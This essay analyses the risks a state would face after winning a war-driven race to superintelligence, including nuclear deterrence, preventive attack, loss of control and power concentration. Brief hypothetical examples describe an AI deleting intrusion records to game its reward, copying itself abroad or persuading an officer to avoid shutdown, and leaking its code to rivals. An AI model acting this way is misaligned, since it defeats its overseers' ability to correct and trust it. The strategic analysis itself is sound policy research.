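# How Much Danger Would a State Still Face After Winning Superintelligence Through Conflict?

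## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. It is still hypothetical, but governments and companies have begun to plan around it. In its 2024 report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as good as the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, has since written that "Superintelligence is arriving" and warned in the same post that people may lose control of it.

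The case for reaching AGI first rests on the belief that the first state to do so will enjoy an overwhelming and enduring advantage over its rivals. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes this belief. If it is right, that state need not fear foreign armies, but it may still have to fear its own AI system and the people who command it. How large would those two dangers be for a state that reached superintelligence through war, sabotage, coercion, or a race under threat of these? Here, "the winner" means the first state to have superintelligence after such a contest, whatever happens to it next.

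In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024), of the research group Convergence Analysis and the University of Oxford, held that a state which developed superintelligence through great-power conflict would do so only with "substantial risk to its survival and power structure", given the safety research and institutional design of the time. They made this claim almost in passing, while discussing the harms of arms races, and several of the ideas behind it need explaining before anyone can judge it.

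### Five terms

A superintelligence would outdo the best human teams at designing weapons, planning campaigns, breaking into networks and persuading officials. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It would also outdo people at AI research, so it could help build its own successor, which could build the next one sooner. Very rapid progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. Rendall and his co-authors think that today's AI coding agents arguably mark its early stages, but they also cite critics, such as the philosopher David Thorstad, who doubt that it will happen.

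A decisive military advantage is a superiority large enough to defeat any rival, including a nuclear power, with acceptable losses. Nuclear powers today are protected by their second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a first attack and be used to retaliate. A state would have a decisive military advantage if it could find every enemy missile submarine and mobile launcher at the same moment, or shoot down whatever the enemy fired back, but not if it merely had better tanks. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would provide this advantage only if it undermined nuclear deterrents and brought a very fast or sudden leap in military capability. If the improvement came gradually, rivals could build their own systems and keep rough parity, or see the danger coming and interfere. The lead is the time by which the front-runner is ahead of its nearest rival. A lead of a few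 months therefore means little when progress is slow but may matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or operators intend. Rendall and colleagues explain that developers train many systems by rewarding measurable results, and that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Suppose a defence ministry rewards a system for keeping down the number of recorded intrusions into its networks. An aligned system would strengthen the networks, while a misaligned one might delete the records. It could do this without malice or consciousness. Rendall and colleagues borrow a comparison from Stephen Hawking, in which someone floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam but has nothing against ants.

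Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. If the ministry's engineers notice the missing records, switch the system off and retrain it, they have had an alignment failure but kept control. They have lost control if they order a shutdown but the system has already copied itself to machines abroad, or has persuaded the officer on duty to leave it running.

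The power structure of a state is the arrangement of offices, forces and laws that determines who governs and who can remove them. In the United States, voters can replace a president, Congress can refuse money, courts can strike down an order and soldiers can refuse an illegal one. In a one-party state, the party leadership, the army and the security services restrain one another. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the Manhattan Trap argument published by AI Frontiers, asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled a superintelligence and how courts could enforce rulings against it. Alignment in the ordinary sense would not help, because a system that perfectly obeyed the agency's head would still leave everyone else without a check on that person.

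### The logic of the Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman were responding to the argument that the United States must not let China develop superintelligence first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had predicted in June 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate states without it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a coalition of democracies to seek robust military superiority through AI. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival. They conclude that a racing state would still face three successive barriers to any outcome it would recognise as a win.

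War is the earliest barrier. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power's leaders would see a rival's project as a threat to their state's existence and have reason to attack its data centres and chip plants before it succeeded. They could not wait until afterwards, because a decisive military advantage would mean that they could no longer deter the winner. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The rival's leaders might not grasp what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, but this is unlikely because it would need so much energy and so many chips and researchers. Or the rival might believe that it could still win.

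Only the third of these looks plausible on their premises, but a rival will believe it can win only when the race is close. The winner would then have a short lead and, as they add, none of the safety margin that advocates of racing often promise. Espionage creates a similar problem, because a rival can keep pace by stealing the research and has more reason to attack if it can't.

The next barrier after war is loss of control, which Katzke and Futerman think is made more likely by the fast progress that a decisive military advantage requires. The last is concentration of power, since the few people in charge of the system would have the same superiority over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. Both barriers remain after the winner has fought a war or been lucky enough to avoid one, and they make up most of the danger it would face.

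All of this is an internal critique, which uses the racers' own assumptions to argue against their conclusion. It works well against someone who holds those assumptions and much less well against someone who does not. It also gives no probability. Katzke and Futerman state that they take no position on how likely loss of control is. They argue that the risk is higher if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage than if it does not. When they sum up that part of their case, they go further and call the probability "high", but the comparison cannot establish this, because a risk may double and still be small. "Substantial risk" is better read as a conditional claim than as a forecast. The claim is tied to the state of research and institutions in December 2024, and others have to estimate the size of the risk.

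The shorter version for AI Frontiers relies on a historical parallel. The United States alone had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and the arms race that followed brought it closer to destruction than it had ever been. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of escalation to nuclear war between one in three and even. The parallel supports the war barrier better than the others, because America's danger after 1949 came from a rival with the same weapon. A bomb does not act on its own, and the monopoly did not end constitutional government at home.

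Rendall and colleagues have since restated the case with three risks that differ from those in *The Manhattan Trap*: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of the system. They mention domestic power only briefly, remarking that an American monopoly could also empower "internal dictators". They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, at least judging by its public conduct.

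Katzke and Futerman conclude from the three barriers that the contest is a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a related result, with the harm from losing control as the key variable.

### Three camps and what each implies for a winner

People who disagree about the winner's prospects often disagree first about what advanced AI will be able to do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published statements into three doctrines.

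Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor with superintelligence to gain overwhelming power over all others. They call this a decisive strategic advantage, which includes economic as well as military dominance. They also expect the operators to keep control of the system, so they see the winner as safe from other states and mostly safe from its own system. Amadori and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether such a state, especially a democracy, could remain stable internally, because whoever controlled the system could overturn any existing authority in a "snap coup". A single engineer might be able to do this by planting a back door in the system.

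Adherents of the extinction doctrine agree about the pace and reach of the technology, but expect people to lose control of it, leading to human extinction or at least permanent disempowerment. On this view, which state gets there first affects little beyond whose laboratory the disaster starts in.

The replacement doctrine is the broadest of the three. Its adherents expect AI to take over much of the work that people do, faster and more cheaply, without giving any state the means to prevail over all others. If they are right, no state wins in the strong sense. The leading state grows richer and perhaps better armed, but its nuclear rivals still deter it, and it faces unemployment, concentrated wealth and mass manipulation. Much of the Manhattan Trap argument would also fail, because its main premise would be false. But a government that believed AI would give it a decisive military advantage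 might still start a war over it.

The dominance and extinction views are closer than their names suggest. People in both camps believe that nobody could restrain a superintelligence built before the alignment problem is solved, but they disagree about whether it will be solved in time. Many people hold views between the two. Amodei, whom Amadori and colleagues cite for the dominance view, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25 percent, a figure that covers misuse and conflict as well as failures of the system itself. So an adviser can't infer from a prediction of dominance that the winner would be safe.

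### What could survive a victory

The population, the state, and the state's form of government are three different things that might survive, and some can survive without the others. Human extinction would end all three. Permanent disempowerment might leave the population alive under a system that no government could overrule, in which case the state would be gone in every sense that matters to a strategist. A coup by the people who run the system would end only the form of government, leaving the population in place and the state with the same borders and army.

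Many loose arguments confuse these. The premise that states care most about survival is about the survival of the state, and a ruler who cared only about that could accept the end of elections to secure it. Katzke and Futerman therefore need a separate argument about concentrated power. They tell American readers that the usual reason for beating China is to defend liberal democracy, so a victory that ended liberal democracy would defeat its own purpose. Their more general wording, about a state's internal power structure, also covers a ruling party, which could lose its place to whichever of its officials controlled the system.

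Some advice to the American government now makes a similar distinction. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises the "Freedom of Action" strategy that the research organisation RAND recommends to the United States. The strategy aims to secure American geopolitical advantage and also to "ensure humanity's survival with agency". The words "with agency" add a condition, because people could survive the arrival of superintelligence and have no say in what came after.

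### Three routes to victory

A state might win a race under threat, in which each side fears attack or sabotage but neither strikes a decisive blow. Rendall and colleagues argue that a preventive war might not come because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may fail to stop a project, and few governments would bomb a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk war, as the United States did over Cuba, if they could see a rival's intelligence explosion under way. The winner of a race under threat keeps its cities and institutions but probably lacks time for safety work. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan* that the United States should build a lead over China and then use it to put safety first. This works only if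 the lead is long enough for that work.

Or the state might win by fighting a war that cripples the rival's project. Katzke and Futerman describe how a state that is falling behind might launch a limited attack with cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, hoping that the fighting will stay contained. They cite a war game about a race to superintelligence in which the runners-up regularly went to war. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* also expects lagging states to attack, and predicts that a highly destructive war between superpowers would follow. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed making the threat of such attacks a standing deterrent, called MAIM; *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* opposes this and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. A state that wins this way ends the war with a longer lead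 but not yet with superintelligence. It could in principle use that lead for safety research, but its data centres may be in ruins and its government on a war footing.

The remaining route is a war won with superintelligence itself. A state that already has it uses it to disarm its rival and shut down every other AI programme. Amadori and colleagues note that a threat might work as well as an attack, and Aschenbrenner hoped that a clear American lead would bring China to accept a deal. If it comes to fighting, the winner will have given an untested system access to weapons and networks, and wide freedom to act, before anyone has had long to learn how it behaves with that freedom. Foreign rivals are then at their weakest, and the winner depends most heavily on its own system and on whoever gives it orders.

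An estimate for one route will not carry over unchanged to another, so it helps to settle which route is in view before taking the judgement in steps:

1. How large is the winner's advantage, and which outside threats remain?
2. How much safety does the contest leave at the moment of winning?
3. Is a system strong enough to defeat armies harder to control?
4. What do tests, incidents and expert surveys show about control today?
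5. Does victory give the winner time to make its system safe?
6. Could a small group use the system to seize the state?
7. Would the winner's institutions last even if nobody seized power?
8. What do the risks come to together, and how do they compare with losing or holding back?

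## How large the winner's advantage is and which outside threats remain

An adviser should begin by writing down what the winner can do, against whom, and for how long, because "global dominance" is too vague to convey any of this. A useful entry might read: "The United States can black out China's power grid and blind its air defences within a day, but it cannot count on sinking all of China's missile submarines. It leads its nearest rival by about six months." This entry makes clear that China could still destroy American cities and that a rival may have its own superintelligence in half a year.

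Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage, a sudden leap in capability and the power to defeat nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "subnuclear dominance" for the position of a state that has made the leap but can't disarm a nuclear power. Such a state could wreck a country's infrastructure with a single cyberattack, but a nuclear-armed victim could still retaliate. The paper calls an advantage that also overturns the nuclear balance a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals at the winner's mercy. People who talk about winning the race often mean a strategic monopoly but give evidence only for subnuclear dominance.

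### The case that the advantage would be decisive

Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's argument that once AI systems do the research that improves AI, a lead of only months could mean having substantially superhuman systems while rivals have roughly human-level ones. The leader would then have superhuman hackers and billions of drones, and its robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He concludes that the advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". Amadori and colleagues explain why such a lead might last. If the best AI systems set the pace of AI research, the state that has them also improves fastest, so its lead grows. Shortages of chips or electricity could slow this process, but the systems could also help relieve those shortages.

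Hendrycks and his co-authors roughly estimate the advantage by supposing 10,000 copies of an AI system that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They also list possible means of defeating a nuclear deterrent, such as missile defence and sensors that make the ocean "transparent" and reveal submarines.

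Nearly all of this is conditional. Nobody has made an ocean transparent, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-shield programme of the 1980s, cost a great deal and never produced an impermeable defence. Their better argument is that superintelligence would speed up all military research, so the winner would not need any particular weapon on the list, as long as some combination of weapons worked, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

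### The case against

The political scientist James Fearon argues that a state is unlikely to gain the means to escape nuclear retaliation, which would require either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

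A disarming strike has to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons at nearly the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps must all go right, and nobody can rehearse the whole operation. The defender can make the strike harder by building decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, and moving its forces at random. Even a superintelligence can't predict movements that a general decides by tossing a coin in private. If submarines became easy to find in the oceans, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and Russia could put them in Lake Baikal. A cyberattack might disable the other side's communications, but only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

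Perfect defence looks harder still, because bombs need not arrive by ballistic missile. Fearon mentions hypersonic missiles, small devices that agents smuggle into enemy cities in advance, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered Russian torpedo that might lie hidden on the seabed. A fractional orbital bombardment system sends a warhead part of the way round the Earth in a low orbit. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026) notes that such a warhead can fly too low for current defences that intercept targets in space. The same paper also points out that a state can retaliate only if someone survives to order the launch, and that leaders have very little time to do so. The United States relies on aircraft that let its leaders keep moving, and on procedures for launching before enemy warheads land.

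Fearon uses North Korea to show what a nuclear force can achieve. The country has about 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy by comparison, yet its weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting risk. A weak state that cares more about the outcome may outbid a strong one. If he is right, even enormous economic growth would not let the winner conquer a nuclear state.

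Fearon assumes that the defender will respond as the attacker improves its sensors. He concedes that AGI could weaken second-strike forces in their current form, and that the speed of the response would depend on politics and organisation. Some countermeasures are quick, such as dispersing launchers or putting bombers in the air, but others, such as new torpedoes or hidden devices, take years. A state that gained its advantage within weeks might therefore face only the quick ones. Fearon also admits that he has no answer to a system that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons. Rendall and colleagues take this objection further, comparing people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This comparison is a reason to be uncertain about the outcome, but not to be confident that the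 winner would succeed.

Another objection is that turning intelligence into armed force takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that AI advances are unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and slow progress in robotics would hold back their manufacture. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm has to go through factories, training and countless small decisions before an army can use it. Aschenbrenner's robot factories are meant to remove this delay, but building the first ones would itself take time.

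Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how far ahead the leader would be. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, a state at level 30 may be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29, whereas racers tend to imagine a single level that gives mastery over everyone below it. The leader would then need a very large lead, which would be hard to maintain. Followers can usually catch up with fewer resources than leaders need to advance, partly by training their own models on the leader's outputs. They can also steal the leader's model. Observers generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five means being able to hold off a determined, well-resourced state. No quick fix will raise them to level four or five within a few months.

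An intelligence explosion could still open a large gap between the winner and its rivals. They answer that it would also raise the risk of losing control, in which case no human government would hold the advantage. They do not regard any of these points as conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly. That seems about right. The evidence against a strategic monopoly is better than the evidence for one, but much of the evidence against it comes from technologies that could not improve themselves.

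### Three hundred warheads

A simple example illustrates Fearon's point about complexity. Suppose the loser has 300 warheads and the winner has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one warhead survives is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Chance that at least one survives | Average number of survivors | Prize needed to justify a strike, as a multiple of the damage from failure |
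|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 3 | 19 |
| 99.9% | 26% | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| 99.99% | 3% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The last column applies a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theory paper on the AGI race. Let π be the probability that a first strike succeeds, D the damage if it fails and I the cost of trying. A strike is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds

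V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

The table sets I to zero and counts the strike as a failure if any warhead survives. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each warhead, success would have to be worth 19 times the damage from retaliation to justify the strike. At 99.9 percent, it would have to be worth only about a third of that damage, and a frightened or ambitious government might well think it was. The paper assumes that the loser of an AGI race has no credible second strike, because an aligned AGI would give its owner complete domination. Fearon disputes that assumption.

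If each of the 300 warheads has a 1 percent chance of surviving for its own separate reason, such as a faulty fuse on the weapon sent to destroy it, the chance that at least one survives is about 95 percent. But warheads share submarines, codes and hiding methods, so they may survive or perish together. Suppose the 300 sit on 60 launchers, five to each, and each launcher's warheads share the same fate. The chance that any survive falls to about 45 percent, but if any do, at least five will. In the extreme case, all 300 depend on a single point of failure, such as whether the winner has really broken the enemy's command system. The winner then has a 99 percent chance of complete success and a 1 percent chance of leaving the entire arsenal intact. The average number of survivors is three in every case, but shared points of failure raise both the chance of complete success and the chance that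 a large number of warheads survive.

Defences multiply the effect of a first strike. If the winner destroys 99 percent of the warheads on the ground and intercepts 90 percent of the rest, each warhead has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, and the chance that at least one does is again 26 percent. To reduce that risk to 1 percent, the winner would need about a 99.997 percent chance of stopping each warhead.

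The winner also could not easily know that its method was this reliable. To be 95 percent confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand attempts, an engineer would need about 3,000 successes in a row under realistic conditions. Simulations could provide that many trials, but not under realistic conditions, because their designers have to guess at whatever the enemy has hidden. A government that expected a disarming strike could also launch its warheads on warning, before the attack was over, or hand the decision to a machine. Either would make accidental war more likely, even if the winner never meant to attack.

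### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The nearest historical test of a lead is the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb. It tested its first in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later, in August 1949. That summer, American intelligence services still thought 1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and other spies helped shorten the lead by passing on the design, and the first Soviet device was close to a copy of the Nagasaki bomb.

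The United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union did not accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman responded with an airlift. Historians still debate whether the bomb deterred a Soviet advance further west. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948 and few aircraft able to carry them, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. The monopoly was not a decisive military advantage, because the consequences of using it would have been too severe.

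Hendrycks and colleagues recall that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise, but no American president ordered them. A winner's advantage therefore depends on what its leaders are willing to do as well as on what its weapons can do. If they will not use their lead to stop a rival, the rival will eventually catch up.

The four-year American atomic monopoly is a poor guide to how long a lead in AI would last. An atomic bomb does not design a better bomb, so the Soviet Union could catch up while the United States made steady progress. In an intelligence explosion, the follower might fall further behind each week, and the lead could grow until nobody can close it. But the lead could also be much shorter than four years, because theft could help the follower much more now. Fuchs delivered information, and Soviet industry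 still had to produce the plutonium. A spy who copies a trained AI model has taken the finished system, and the follower needs only the chips and skilled staff to run it.

### Preventive attack and mutual sabotage

A state that expects to lose everything has a reason to strike first. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI might tempt states to go to war, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They say the answer depends on several variables, not on the technology alone. Most discussion concerns the state that is falling behind, but the front-runner could also attack to secure its advantage by stopping its rival from catching up.

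In another chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller argues that an AI race will lead to more wars only if leaders become more interested in using force and deterrence fails to stop them. Leaders' beliefs matter more here than the facts. Even if Fearon is right that a disarming strike is out of reach, a government that feared one might still start a war. The first premise in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* is that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or that China would cease to be a great power. If Chinese leaders expect a smaller loss, they have much less reason to risk nuclear war.

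History offers some reassurance that rivals might not attack. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack. Zvi observes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that such strikes have been rare even where they made strategic sense, and that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it getting the bomb. Superintelligence is also harder to recognise in advance than a bomb, so leaders could more easily persuade themselves that nothing was happening.

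Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the threat of mutual sabotage already deters states from seeking a strategic monopoly, or soon will. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would begin with covert operations against a threatening project and could escalate to cyberattacks or missile strikes on its data centres. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence on a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which a government should attack.

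Zvi objects that MAIM requires every government to take superintelligence seriously, know that a rival does too, and expect the rival to intervene and either succeed or start a total war. He also doubts that sabotage would delay a rival by more than a few months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence might gain useful time but could not last, because better algorithms and chips would eventually make the big, visible data centres unnecessary. If projects meanwhile became well protected against hackers and spies, missiles would be the only threat left, and a mistaken belief about one data centre could lead to nuclear escalation.

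These criticisms are reasons to doubt that rivals would stop the eventual winner, and also that the winner could stop the loser. A government that can't destroy hundreds of AI sites before it has superintelligence will reach it while its rival's programme is still running, unless it has already fought a very destructive war.

### Threats that could outlast the victory

Nuclear weapons that survive the conflict are the most immediate threat. Even if the winner does not want to invade anyone, imposing terms such as an end to the loser's AI programme would mean asking a nuclear-armed government to accept permanent inferiority. That government could launch or threaten a limited nuclear strike in response. Aschenbrenner hoped to avoid this by offering rivals a deal that guaranteed non-interference in their affairs, but a state that could break its promises without penalty might struggle to make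 the offer credible.

Copies of the winner's own system may last longer than the warheads. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights. A stored copy gives no sign of itself until someone runs it, unlike a missile submarine, which makes noise and has to come home. The winner could watch for the chips and electricity needed to run a copy, but it could never be sure it had found them all. Rendall and colleagues mention a stranger possibility, raised by Lukas Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2016, that a misaligned system might send its source code to foreign governments, with instructions and a promise to help them dominate the world. The winner would then face a foreign rival because it had lost control of its own system.

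Sabotage is the threat the winner's advantage is most likely to reduce. Zvi expects human saboteurs to become less effective as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors, and he expects cyberattacks to become harder once targets defend themselves seriously. But the winner's supply lines might still be exposed. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and a blockade or bombardment of the island would hurt a state that had superintelligence but not enough factories of its own.

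The loser's unfinished AI system is an underrated threat. A rival keeps racing only while it thinks it can win, so it is likely to be close behind when the race ends. Its government would then have an unfinished system nearly as powerful as the winner's and a strong reason to complete it quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials who feared defeat might tolerate a double-digit percentage chance of losing control. If they did lose control, the winner would suffer too, because the system could copy itself to other countries. Making its own system safe would not protect the winner from this. The winner would have to stop the loser's project, which brings back the danger from the loser's surviving warheads, or help the loser make it safe.

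The winner would also face states that were not in the race. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) describes a shift from a nuclear balance that Washington and Moscow dominated to a less stable one among three powers. An American victory over China would leave Russia's arsenal intact, and several smaller nuclear states might also regard an all-powerful America as a threat. The warhead calculation should use the total that all possible enemies could fire, since a strike that disarmed only one of them would alarm the rest. Any of these states could also hold a stolen model. Even a complete victory over other governments would leave individuals and small groups whom AGI helps to make biological or chemical weapons, and Fearon expects the greater physical danger to come from them.

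### Dominance abroad and normal life at home

People most often go wrong at this step by assuming total dominance abroad and ordinary conditions at home. They imagine a system that can outwit every foreign general and disarm every rival, yet they expect a ministry to direct it and a legislative committee to oversee it, as they would a new fighter aircraft.

The foreign threats that remain depend on whether AGI disrupts nuclear deterrence. A commentary published by LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, argues that if it does not, the winner will not "rule the world", and that if it does, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins. The answer also affects the dangers at home. A system too weak to defeat a nuclear power leaves most of the foreign threats in place, though its operators may find it easier to restrain. A system strong enough to remove those threats would be at least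 as dangerous if it escaped control, and whoever commanded it could use it against compatriots who have no nuclear weapons to deter them. An adviser may assume either kind of system but has to keep that assumption throughout the estimate. Fearon doubts that the stronger system will exist, but he writes that if AGI did bring godlike powers, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no mechanism of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them.

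## How much safety the contest leaves at the moment of winning

By the time a state wins, its developers will have made most of the choices that determine how safe its system is, including how long to test it, how many people should look for its flaws, and how much it may do without human approval. An adviser therefore has to ask how long thorough precautions would take, whether the state's lead is long enough to allow them, and how much each side fears losing.

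### How a contest reduces precaution

The contest most obviously leaves less time for safety work. A laboratory that would like to study a new system for a year may deploy it after a month if it thinks a rival needs only two. The contest may also leave fewer staff and chips for this work. Katzke and Futerman expect racing states to move resources from research on control to research on capabilities. Something similar may already have happened under commercial pressure. OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. According to a press report that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, it broke this promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024.

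Rivals also stop telling each other what they have learned. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that secrecy would hamper public debate about the risks. If a Chinese laboratory found that a common training method taught systems to hide their mistakes, American researchers would badly need to know, but a wartime government would be unlikely to let the laboratory publish. Katzke and Futerman warn that security measures such as isolating computers from outside networks and watching staff closely may put off the best researchers, and that gathering the work in a few guarded sites makes it easier to destroy in one attack.

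Even an attack that destroys chips at random can cut safety work by a larger share than development. Suppose a project uses 80 percent of its chips to build its system and 20 percent to test it, and then missiles destroy half of all its chips. If its commanders want to slow down as little as possible, they will use every remaining chip for building and none for testing.

The Second World War offers weak evidence that states rush new technology during a conflict. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) cites Richard Danzig's figure that aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people during the war, while the armed forces moved rapidly from biplanes to jets. Part of that toll reflects how many new pilots the country had to train. Leaders can also accept more risk in how they use a weapon. President Eisenhower gave American commanders in Europe advance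 authority to use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion, although he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" might start a nuclear war. A government racing to superintelligence would have to make a similar choice about whether to let its system act without waiting for approval.

### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple game to model how much safety a race removes. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

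A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

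Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ and its chosen safety s. If the laggard lets the leader win, it can expect a value of s(1 − e), because the leader's system succeeds with probability s and the laggard values that success at 1 − e. To win instead, the laggard has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It values its own success at 1, so it can expect about s − Δ from winning. It will therefore undercut the leader only if

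s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can be as careful as Δ/e without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it. It has no reason to be less careful, since it would win anyway and would only make a disaster more likely. Safety cannot exceed 1, so

winner's safety = min(1, Δ/e).

This matches the result that Armstrong and colleagues give. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, derive it again as a limiting case of a more general model, and show that the loser's safety is (1 − e) times the winner's. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

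| Enmity | Loser's safety | Winner's safety, which is also the chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 100% |

These numbers are easier to interpret as time. One unit of capability is what a team gains by dropping every precaution. If full precautions would delay a project by 30 months, a lead of 0.2 equals six months. When enmity is 1, the rival takes no precautions, and the leader can spend six months on safety before the rival catches up. When enmity is 0.5, the rival spends six months on its own precautions, so the leader can spend twelve.

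A lead does not guarantee safety, though people often treat the two as the same. Leaders who promise to use their lead for precautions may be sincere, and in the model they do use all of it. But a six-month lead gives full safety if the precautions take three months, and only a fifth of full safety if they take 30 months and the rival takes no precautions.

The model also assumes that a fifth of the precautions brings a fifth of the protection. If easy early tests catch most of the flaws, the winner will get more than 20 percent of the protection. If its system stays dangerous until somebody solves one hard problem in the final months, it will get less. The 20 percent figure is meant to illustrate how the pressures work, not to serve as a forecast.

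### Why open conflict means high enmity

According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, enmity can be high either because the states are already bitter rivals or because the technology is so powerful that losing would badly damage the loser's security. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its only competitor had been Britain. States rarely skip many precautions when developing a new tank or fighter jet, even against a bitter rival, because coming second does them little harm.

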